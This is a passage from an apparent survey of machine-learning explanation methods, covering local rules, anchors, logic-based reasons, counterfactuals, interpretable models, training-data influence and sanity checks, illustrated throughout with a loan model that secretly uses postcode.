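Near a single case, a surrogate can be both simpler and more faithful than a global one, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) points out. Where LIME fits a linear model, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, fit a decision tree. Their method, LORE, first generates artificial neighbours of the case x with a genetic algorithm, which starts with copies of x, mixes and alters their features at random and keeps the fittest. The fitness of a neighbour z is

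fitness(z) = [z gets the desired decision] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. One run looks for close neighbours of x that get the same decision, and another looks for ones that get the opposite decision. The tree therefore learns from a balanced set of cases on both sides of the boundary.

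LORE then extracts both kinds of explanation from the tree. In an example from the paper, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is denied a loan. Her path through the tree gives the rule that clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900 are denied. Four other paths end in approval, and LORE keeps those that require the fewest changes. Here it keeps two, which require only an income above 900 or a different job. These paths give counterfactual rules, which cover a range of approved applicants instead of a single one.

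Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three data sets. On German credit records, the local trees had a fidelity of 0.988, again as an F1 score, against 0.571 for one global tree. Both scores are inflated because the researchers measured fidelity on the same cases they used to train the trees. A more informative measure is how often a tree agrees with the model on the case being explained. The local trees did so for 92.5 per cent of the credit applicants and 94.2 per cent of the defendants in a criminal-justice data set, compared with 88.0 and 90.2 per cent for the global tree. In the remaining cases, the rule leads to the opposite of the model's decision, but software can detect this and withhold the rule.

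For the refused loan applicant, LORE might use a sample of four people: the applicant and three others who each differ from her in one feature. The model refuses two of the four and approves two. A tree that splits on debt first gives the correct rule for her refusal and two counterfactual rules: "low debt, approve" and "high debt and favoured postcode, approve". An officer would see at once that the model wrongly uses postcode. But "low debt, approve" is false for anyone with a low income. The tree misses this because the only low-income person in the sample had high debt. If the officer applies the rule to the next applicant, she may wrongly conclude that the model made a mistake.

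### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also developed LIME, tried to solve this problem in *Anchors* (2018) by making the reach of a rule explicit. They define two quantities for a rule A that applies to the case x. Its precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying A that get the same output as x. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy A. An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a set threshold, usually 95 per cent, and the algorithm looks for the anchor with the largest coverage.

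The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step the algorithm estimates the precision of many candidate rules, and each estimate requires running the model. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, spending most of its runs on the candidates that are still hard to tell apart. It also keeps the ten best candidates instead of one, so that an unlucky early choice does not ruin the result.

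If all eight loan applicants are equally likely, the rule "high debt, refuse" has a precision of 75 per cent, because the model refuses three of the four applicants with high debt. Adding "postcode outside the favoured area" raises the precision to 100 per cent but lowers the coverage from 50 to 25 per cent. If the precision threshold is 95 per cent, the officer sees the longer rule and learns about postcode.

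The result changes if the applicants are not equally likely. Suppose that only 3 per cent of people with high debt have both a high income and a favoured postcode. Then "high debt, refuse" has a precision of 97 per cent, which passes the threshold, and the algorithm chooses it over the longer rule because it has larger coverage. Postcode disappears from the explanation because the people whom the fault favours are among the few exceptions that the threshold allows.

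In tests on three data sets with three models each, an anchor covered on average between 28.6 per cent of cases, for a simple model of loan defaults, and 1.1 per cent, for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again. An anchor with such low coverage gives no information about nearly 99 per cent of cases, so Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing a set of anchors that overlap little. For another model of re-arrest, whose anchors covered 4.8 per cent of cases on average, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half.

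Precision on new cases was high, but in two of the nine combinations it fell slightly below 95 per cent. The guarantee applies to the altered inputs that the algorithm generates, and real cases may differ from them. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that anchors become long and narrow near a decision boundary. An income model gave one man a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including his race, sex and country, so the rule was little more than a description of him. Borderline cases are also the ones in which a small unfair bonus changes the decision, as it does for the refused loan applicant.

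Even so, an anchor can expose a serious fault in a model. In the re-arrest data, one anchor showed that the model predicted a new arrest for unmarried black men with one to five earlier offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

### Reasons without exceptions

Logic-based methods allow no exceptions at all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, work with minimal sufficient reasons. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

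f(z) = f(x) for every input z that has the same values as x on S

and it is minimal if no smaller set within S has this property. The refused applicant has only one, high debt together with a postcode outside the favoured area. High debt is not enough by itself, however rare the exceptions are, because there is a possible applicant with high debt whom the model approves.

To establish such a guarantee, a program translates the model into logical formulas and uses a solver, a general-purpose tool for logical problems, to prove that no input with these values gets another output. Sampling cannot prove this. A simple way to find a minimal reason is to start with all the features and try to drop each in turn, which takes one proof per feature. With 30 yes-or-no features, each proof has to cover up to a billion inputs, though a good solver doesn't check them one by one.

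Finding the smallest of all sufficient reasons is even harder. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), one method includes an NP-hard step. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in reasonable time, although modern solvers often succeed in practice. Ignatiev and colleagues write that their approach applies to any existing machine-learning model with minor adaptations. That claim is about what logic can express, and does not guarantee that the solver will finish before an overseer has to decide.

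The guarantee also covers inputs that could never occur. A condition may remain in the reason only because it rules out an impossible applicant, which makes the explanation longer without helping the officer learn anything about real applicants.

### How reasons and changes are related

The counterpart of a minimal sufficient reason is a minimal change, a set of features that can reverse the decision if their values change, when no smaller part of the set can. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that each kind of explanation determines the other. Every minimal sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the minimal changes: it contains at least one feature from each of them, and removing any feature would leave some minimal change without one. Every minimal change is likewise a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient reasons.

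The argument is short. If a reason shared no feature with some change, one could make the change while the reason remained true. The decision would then have to flip and stay the same at once. The loan model shows the pattern:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, high debt, other postcode | Refuse | Debt and postcode | Debt; postcode |
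| Low income, high debt, other postcode | Refuse | Income; debt and postcode | Income and debt; income and postcode |
| Low income, low debt, other postcode | Refuse | Income | Income |
| High income, high debt, favoured postcode | Approve | Income and postcode | Income; postcode |

Changing either the refused applicant's debt or her postcode alone would reverse the decision, so a rule that explains the refusal has to include both. The rule is the safer explanation in her case because there is only one and it includes postcode, whereas one of her two counterfactuals leaves postcode out.

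The rule gives no such protection to the applicant with a low income, high debt and another postcode. "Low income, refuse" is a complete reason and has no exceptions. It is also shorter than the reason that includes postcode, so software that looks for the smallest reason will return it. Both of her minimal changes include income, but only one includes postcode.

The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a feature therefore appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal change. An overseer with the full list of either kind can tell whether a feature plays any part in a decision, so she can choose whichever list is faster to compute. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that for decision trees, software can find all the minimal changes in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but no such bound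 holds for finding all the sufficient reasons.

Even complete lists cover only one case. For the applicant with a low income and low debt, postcode appears in neither list. It appears for four of the eight possible applicants. An officer who checks a few files may happen to pick only from the other four and get complete, correct explanations that don't reveal the fault.

### Searching for a counterfactual

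Most counterfactual software does not list every minimal change. It looks for one good example, and the standard formulation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the candidate counterfactual, and y′ the output that the user wants, such as a score of 0.6. The squared term penalises a candidate for missing this target, and the distance d(x, x′) penalises it for differing from the original. The weight λ balances the two, and the algorithm raises λ until the candidate comes close enough to the target. The usual distance divides the absolute change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adds up the results. If incomes vary more than monthly debt payments, an extra 1,000 in income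 counts for less than an extra 1,000 in debt payments. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features.

For the refused applicant, what the officer learns depends on the distance measure. Both one-step counterfactuals score 0.7, so neither is closer to the target. If the software counts moving house as a larger change than paying off debt, which seems reasonable, it returns the counterfactual about debt. Guidotti and colleagues note that Wachter and colleagues themselves got considerably different counterfactuals with different distances.

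Later work has added further requirements, of which diversity helps the overseer most. DiCE, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises their average failure to reach the target plus their average distance from the original, minus a reward for diversity:

(1/k) · Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) · Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

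The determinant det(K) is 0 if two of the counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Suppose the distance is the number of features that differ, and DiCE has to find two counterfactuals for the refused applicant. If it selects one with low debt and one with a favoured postcode, they differ in two features, so det(K) = 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89. If it selects one with low debt and one with both low debt and a favoured postcode, they differ in one feature, and det(K) is 0.75. The first pair is also closer to her on average. DiCE therefore selects the first pair, and the officer sees that postcode alone can reverse the decision.

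Plausibility requires the counterfactual to resemble a real person. If the loan formula accepts values between 0 and 1, the Wachter search can reach a score of 0.6 by setting postcode to 0.5, but a real applicant lives either inside a favoured area or outside it. Some methods therefore restrict the search to values that occur, or to regions where the training data contain enough similar cases. This can make the explanation less clear. If distance to the branch always changes with postcode, a plausible counterfactual has to change both, and the officer can't tell which one the model uses.

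Causal feasibility concerns the consequences of a change in the real world. The applicant with a low income and high debt must change at least two features to get a loan. But a better-paid job might also allow her to pay off the debt, so a single action could be enough. Methods that account for this need a causal model of how the features affect one another, which a bank seldom has. The overseer can often do without such a model, because direct queries are enough to show what causes a system's decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that these queries need not reveal anything about causes outside the system.

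### One counterfactual among many

Plausibility and feasibility mainly serve the applicant, who wants to know what she can do to get a loan. For her, "pay off your debt" is useful and "live somewhere else" is close to an insult. An overseer, however, needs to see whether decisions depend on features that people cannot change at will, such as race, sex and age, because discrimination law focuses on them. Guidotti and colleagues mention in a footnote that their method could be adjusted to avoid unrealistic rules, since an individual cannot lower her age or change her race or gender. If a bank makes this adjustment for its customers and then shows the same explanations to its compliance officers, it removes evidence of discrimination that they are looking for.

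Fernández-Loría and colleagues also define a counterfactual explanation as a minimal change, and stress that one decision can have many such explanations. In their example, a system flags a card payment made abroad and in a casino. Removing either fact would have prevented the flag, so each is an explanation. To handle the large number of explanations, they rank them by relevance in context and consider only what happens when a piece of evidence is absent. For instance, the software might treat an unusual type of purchase as absent by replacing it with the cardholder's most common type.

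This narrows the search a great deal, but the choice of replacement value matters as much as the choice of reference did for feature attributions. If most of the bank's applicants have low debt and live outside the favoured area, replacing the refused applicant's debt with the most common value reverses the decision, but replacing her postcode changes nothing because she already has the most common one. Postcode would then never appear among the explanations for her refusal. It would appear in an explanation for her counterpart in the favoured area, whose loan was approved. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that this kind of explanation generally applies to decisions that depart from the default, such as flagging a payment. A bank that treats approval as the default and explains only its refusals would therefore miss the effect of postcode.

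Counterfactuals do have an advantage over attributions here. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, as happened with the refused applicant's income, which had a large Shapley value. A correct counterfactual that changes only postcode proves that postcode can decide a case. If no such counterfactual appears on the screen, the officer can't conclude anything from that without knowing that the software searched all the alternatives and allowed postcode to vary.

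### Models that need no separate explanation

If explanations leave out so much, a bank could instead use a model that its staff can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using models that are interpretable from the start, because trying to explain opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. Interpretable models include short lists of rules, small decision trees and scorecards, which add up points for each feature.

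The loan model supports her case. It is almost a scorecard, with one line for income, one for debt and one for the combination of income and postcode. An officer reading the formula would quickly find the fault, without having to choose a reference, a threshold or a distance. She would also know that she had read the whole model, which she could not know from any collection of local rules.

The main objection to interpretable models is that using one often means sacrificing accuracy, as Bastani and colleagues wrote in 2017. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, disputes that this sacrifice is necessary, saying that most people never try to build an interpretable model and that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque one. A bank can settle the question for its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them. If a small decision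 tree reproduces 99 per cent of an opaque model's decisions, the bank should have to explain what it gains from the opaque model's other 1 per cent.

Another problem, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, is that almost no rule-based model is suitable for text or images, because there are too many possible features. Rudin thinks interpretable models could replace opaque ones in fields including computer vision. But her argument is easier to accept for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, as in lending or bail, than for a head scan with millions of pixels.

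Fernández-Loría and colleagues add that replacing the model may not be possible when a system combines several models, and that a comprehensible model doesn't automatically make each of its decisions comprehensible. An applicant whose scorecard has 40 lines may still want to know which ones she would have to change. This objection doesn't really count against Rudin's argument, since software can find counterfactuals for a scorecard too, and with far less computation than for a neural network.

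More important for the overseer, a readable formula shows which columns the model uses but not what they are proxies for. If the bank's scorecard used distance to the nearest branch instead of postcode, she could read every line and still take distance for a harmless measure of convenience.

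## Training influence: tracing behaviour to training examples

The bank's model learned its postcode term from records of past loans. A training-influence explanation identifies the records that mattered most for a given output, whereas attributions, rules and counterfactuals describe the finished model without showing a loan officer where the term came from. If faulty records caused a bad decision, the bank can correct them and retrain, so training-influence explanations are more directly useful than the others for repairing a model.

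### Removing one example

The underlying question is how the output would differ if the bank had left out one record and trained the model again. The bank can find this out directly by removing the record and retraining, a method called leave-one-out retraining. But ranking 50,000 records this way would require 50,000 training runs, which would take almost a year at ten minutes each.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoid the retraining with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits example z. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. If one example gets a little extra weight ε, its gradient is no longer balanced, and the parameters shift until the gradients cancel again. The size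 of the shift depends on how sharply the average loss curves around the minimum. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. The influence of the extra weight on the parameters is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing one of n examples amounts to a weight change of −1/n, so it changes the parameters by about (1/n) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

A mean is the simplest model to try this on. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)² is their mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. To estimate this change without recomputing the mean, we need the gradient for the number 10, which is θ − z = 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian, which is 1. The estimate is (1/5) · (−6)/1 = −1.2. It is too small because it divides by five, although only four numbers remain. With n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is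 80 per cent here and 99.9 per cent with a thousand numbers.

An overseer cares about outputs more than parameters. To get the effect on the loss for a particular case, one multiplies by that case's own gradient:

change in loss for z_test ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

If the test case is the number 3, its gradient is 1, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 lowers its loss by 1.2. The loss actually falls by 0.375, from 0.5 to 0.125. The estimate has the right sign but is about three times the actual drop, because the formula approximates a curved loss with a straight line. This is close to the worst case, since the 10 is an extreme outlier in a tiny data set.

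The size of the Hessian is a practical obstacle, since a network with 10 million parameters has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the whole matrix by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once for each test case. They then need only one dot product for each training example.

Readers of influence scores need to know which sign convention the software uses. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the example supports the prediction, so removing it would lower the model's confidence. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), a positive score means that the example is harmful because it pushes the model away from the correct answer.

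### Influential examples and similar ones

A simpler way to connect an output with training data is to retrieve the training examples that most resemble the case, its nearest neighbours. Koh and Liang show why these may not be the most influential examples. Examples that the model fits badly have larger gradients and therefore more influence, even if they are unlike the case. An example also has more influence if few others constrain the model in the same direction.

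In one test, a neural network correctly classified a picture of a fish, and one of the training images that helped it most showed a dog. In another, a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s did worse on a particular 7 because of another 7 in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search would have counted the training image as support.

The loan model shows what an officer might learn from influence. Suppose the bank fitted the formula by least squares to old repayment records, with equal numbers for each of the eight types of applicant, and the formula misses two of those records by the same amount. One record is from an applicant exactly like the refused woman, and the other is from her counterpart in the favoured area. The first has five times as much influence on the refused woman's score as the second. If the formula had no postcode term, they would have equal influence, so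 the comparison reveals the fault, but the officer has to think of making it. A list of the most influential records would mostly show people with high incomes from outside the favoured area. The officer could easily find that reassuring, since a model ought to learn from similar people.

Influence is easier to interpret when only a few training examples cause an error. Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The data contained 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. Its coefficients didn't clearly reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature that marked children. But when training patients were ranked by their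 influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients, so an overseer who saw the ranking would have a good idea of what to check.

Someone inspecting influential training examples can't rely on faulty ones to look faulty. Koh and Liang used influence to design attacks on an image classifier. They attacked 591 test images separately, altering one training image for each so slightly that people could not see the change. This reversed the prediction for 335 of the test images. Altering two training images per test image reversed 77 per cent of the predictions.

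### A different question in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for simple models such as logistic regression, where Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also found a correlation of 0.86 between the two on a small neural network that violated the assumptions. That network had only 2,616 parameters, and when they retrained it without an example, they started from its existing parameters.

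Later results for neural networks were much worse. Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining, and that their accuracy varied with the network's width, depth and training details.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke this mismatch down into five parts:

- Starting point. Influence functions describe retraining that begins at the current parameters. Leave-one-out retraining normally begins from scratch, and a neural network may then settle at a different minimum.
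- Damping. To make the Hessian invertible, the software adds a term that in effect penalises large changes to the parameters.
- Unfinished training. Engineers often stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining then mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of training for longer.
- Linearisation. The estimate follows a straight line, as it did for the mean.
- Solver error. The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

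Most of the mismatch came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. Linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions fairly accurately approximate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It describes what happens when one adjusts the trained model to fit a given example less well, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were.

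Whether this makes the method useful depends on what the overseer wants to know. To find mislabelled records, she only needs a ranking that puts suspicious ones near the top, and Bae and colleagues argue that their quantity works as well as retraining for this. But an applicant who asks whether the bank would have refused her without certain records is asking what a retrained model would have decided, and for a neural network an influence function may give her the wrong answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

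### Other estimates

Several methods replace or simplify the inverse Hessian. They differ in what they measure as well as in speed:

- TracIn uses copies of the model saved during training. At each one, it multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the test case, and it adds up the results. The sum estimates how much the training steps on that example directly lowered the loss on the test case. It ignores the way an early step can change the effect of later ones.
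- TRAK compresses each gradient with a random projection, which makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert, and averages over several models. It estimates the effect on a typical newly trained model and not on the particular one in use.
- Unrolled methods trace the effect of each example through the sequence of training updates. One of them, SOURCE, approximates this calculation, and MAGIC carries it out exactly.
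- Retrieval methods look for similar examples, either by shared words or by the model's internal representations. They do not estimate what would happen if an example were missing.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats the weight of each training example as an adjustable number and differentiates the model's output with respect to all these weights, working backwards through the entire training run. This requires smooth training, in which a small change in the example weights has a small and regular effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work.

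### Checking the estimates against retraining

Researchers can't retrain a large model once for every example, so they usually test these methods on batches. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Ilyas and Engstrom compute as follows:

1. They remove a random set of training examples, such as 1 per cent of the data.
2. They retrain the model without this set and record its loss on a test case.
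3. They use the attribution method to predict the same loss without retraining, in effect by adding up the influence of the removed examples.
4. They repeat this for many random sets and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual losses.

A score of 1 means the method ranks all the sets correctly, and 0 means its ranking is no better than chance. A method can score 1 even if the sizes it predicts are wrong.

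Chance also affects retraining, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. Two training runs on identical data therefore produce different models, and no method can attribute this variation to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the random choices so they can ask how one specific model would have turned out with different training data. An overseer has the same question, because she is responsible for the model in use, not for the average of all the models the bank might have trained.

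Under these conditions, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a network that classifies small images and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods scored about 0.25 on the images and did no better than chance on the language model. However, MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each output, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On the image data set, each calculation took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC (which approximates the Hessian in compact form) were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single output, but they need hardly any more computation when there are more outputs to explain.

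Sharing MAGIC's computation across many outputs has so far lost much of its accuracy. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) explained 500 outputs with 100 backward passes through training, each covering a combination of outputs. The best method scored 0.45 on images and 0.55 on a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 with all 500 passes.

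A high LDS shows that a method works for random sets of training examples, but an overseer is more likely to ask about a particular group, such as all the loans from one branch. The linear prediction also becomes less accurate as more data is removed. In the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, the exact method scored 0.91 when they removed 1 per cent of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5 per cent. Koh and Liang had already named the effect of a whole subpopulation as an open problem.

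### Language models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used EK-FAC to make the Hessian manageable and estimated the quantity that Bae and colleagues had proposed, so their scores are not meant to predict the results of retraining from scratch.

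OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match proves that the text was in the training data, which helps an overseer who suspects the model of copying. But it doesn't show that the output depended on that passage, since the model might have written the same sentence without it. *DataDignity* (2026) also relies on matching, but its software learns from examples which responses and documents belong together.

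At this scale, the main obstacle for gradient methods is the trade-off between accuracy, storage and time. Recomputing the gradients of all the training examples each time someone asks about an output is slow, while storing them in compressed form takes space and loses information. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Their method, also called LoRIF, compresses the gradients further than its predecessor, LoGRA.

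| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, most accurate setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA, most accurate setting | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small setting | 0.14 | 4 GiB | 3 seconds |
| Similarity of representations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Retrieving the examples that the model represents most similarly (last row) was fast and took little compute, but it predicted almost nothing about retraining. The other scores are moderate at best. Li and colleagues also checked more directly on a small task with 1,024 training examples, removing 50 examples one at a time and retraining with many different random choices. LoRIF's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

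The researchers then applied LoRIF to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The most accurate setting needed 1.3 tebibytes of storage and 14 minutes for 1,000 outputs. Repeatedly retraining a model this large is impractical, so they took one more training step on the top-ranked examples and measured whether the model's original answer became more likely. LoRIF did up to 2.2 times as well as LoGRA on this test, which is a weaker check than retraining. The experiment also left out pre-training, which gives a language model most of its knowledge. Software for tracing training influence continues to get faster, and the library in *dattri-LLM* (2026) is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest existing ones, according to its developers.

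Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested attribution methods on a model with four billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents each method ranked in its top N. TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10 per cent when each appeared in 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout.

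That result doesn't show that text search is a good measure of influence in general. The invented facts contained distinctive names, which made the right documents easy to find by searching for those words. There is no such name to search for when tracing a loan model's preference for certain postcodes.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure of the gradient methods to two causes. First, only a few words in a document carry the relevant fact, but the usual score averages over every word. Second, the usual loss shrinks the gradient of any word that the model already predicts with confidence. If the model gives the crucial word a probability of 0.99, that word's gradient shrinks to a hundredth of what it would otherwise be. They changed the loss to remove this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. In one setting, these changes increased the share of correct documents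 found by a simple gradient method from 1 to 100 per cent. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, which deletes the top-ranked documents, retrains the model and measures how far its factual accuracy falls. For TRAK, the drop in accuracy grew from 8 to 40 per cent, so the improved ranking found far more of the documents that the model's accuracy depended on. Some of the poor results for influence methods therefore came from fixable choices. However, the experiments covered only single-token answers, and an overseer of a chatbot usually has to judge whole paragraphs.

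Repetition in the training data causes a further problem, which better estimates of influence cannot fix. If thousands of old records each contributed slightly to the loan model's preference for one area, removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Every influence score would be small and correct, and the officer could not single out a record to blame. She would have to add up the influence of a whole group, so she would already need to suspect that group.

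### People and training examples

Experiments in which people use training examples to find errors appear to be much rarer than comparisons with retraining. Koh and Liang simulated one with a spam filter. They gave a random 10 per cent of the training emails the wrong label and ranked all the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those that the model fitted worst. But the researchers assumed that a person checking an email would immediately recognise a wrong label.

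How much a real inspector would gain depends on the data. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, the ten most harmful training examples for one misread handwritten digit all had wrong labels, but only three of the ten for one misread chest X-ray did. Since 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong, ten examples chosen at random would include two wrong labels on average, and three or more about a third of the time. One X-ray is therefore too little evidence to treat the three as meaningful, as the paper does. A radiologist with this list would also have to examine seven correctly labelled scans to find the three mislabelled ones.

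*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (2021) presents CINCER, software that checks labels as they are collected. When a new label looks suspicious, CINCER shows the person an influential earlier example that conflicts with it, and the person can correct either one. The most influential examples are often outliers that have little in common with the new case, so the person may not understand why they appear. CINCER therefore selects only earlier examples whose label agrees with the model's prediction for the new case. This makes the conflict easier to see but hides some influential examples.

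Similar training examples can make people less critical when they judge a model's outputs. In an experiment with 165 participants in *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), people rated a classifier's readings of handwritten digits, with or without training examples as explanations. With the examples, they rated wrong readings as more correct, while their ratings of right readings did not change. The paper's explanation is that the examples show the model working consistently from mislabelled data. If the model reads a badly written 9 as a 4, for instance, the explanation may show a similar digit labelled 4, which makes the mistake seem reasonable. The same example could have alerted participants to a bad label, but their task was to rate the reading, not check the data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested feature attributions and found that people who assessed a model trained on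 mislabelled images relied mainly on its predicted labels.

An example also helps only people who can interpret it. A loan officer can read an old loan file, but she could not tell whether a head scan in the training data is labelled correctly. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) examined this difference with 96 participants, who saw three training images while judging how a classifier had read familiar digits and digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The software chose those images by similarity, so the study cannot show whether people would judge better if they saw the examples that had influenced the output.

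## Tests on models with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether an explanation shows what a model uses is to build a model with a known defect and check whether explanations of its outputs reveal the defect. The loan model's formula, for example, contains a postcode term, so anyone can check whether an explanation shows that the model uses postcode. A bank can't run this check on a model it has trained on its own records, because nobody knows for certain which faults that model has.

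Researchers plant faults in larger models by corrupting the training data or damaging the trained network. They can then measure how much the faulty model's explanations differ from those of a sound model, or show people the explanations and ask whether they would trust the model.

### Scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested feature attributions for images, which are usually displayed as heat maps over the pixels. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer after another starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage. This destroys what the classifier has learned, so a map that explains the classifier must change too. The same check on the loan model would put random numbers into the scoring formula. If the bars for income, debt and postcode stayed the same length, they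 could not be describing the model.

Maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, barely changed. The study's code repository, *sanity checks saliency*, corrects an earlier version of the paper that said they didn't change at all. The signed attributions from integrated gradients lost their correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture several stages later.

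The bird remains visible because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's accumulated gradient by the difference between that pixel and the reference. If the reference is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero, whatever the network computes. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the explanation of almost any network. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model, and its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. An overseer who trusts a map because it picks out the bird may therefore be relying on a property of the photograph rather than of the network.

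In another check, the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels but did no better than chance on new images. The maps from integrated gradients still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst might have mistaken them for genuine explanations.

A method that fails these checks can't help anyone debug a model. Passing them shows only that the map depends on the weights and the labels. Shapley values for the loan model also depend on its formula, but with the wrong reference they still give postcode a zero. Failure can also be hard to judge by eye. If a picture contains only a bird, a trained network and a scrambled one may both respond mainly to the bird, and their maps would then look alike without either being wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) recasts the checks in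 causal terms and criticizes the experiments.

### Spoiled training data

Many real models have learned from flawed data, while few have random weights. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* planted such a flaw by pasting every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the matching animal.

Most of the 15 attribution methods in the study revealed that the model relied on the background. An ideal map would put all its weight there. On a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against this ideal, and the other two scored below 0.1. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser target, but the researchers built that target partly from each method's own map of the empty background.

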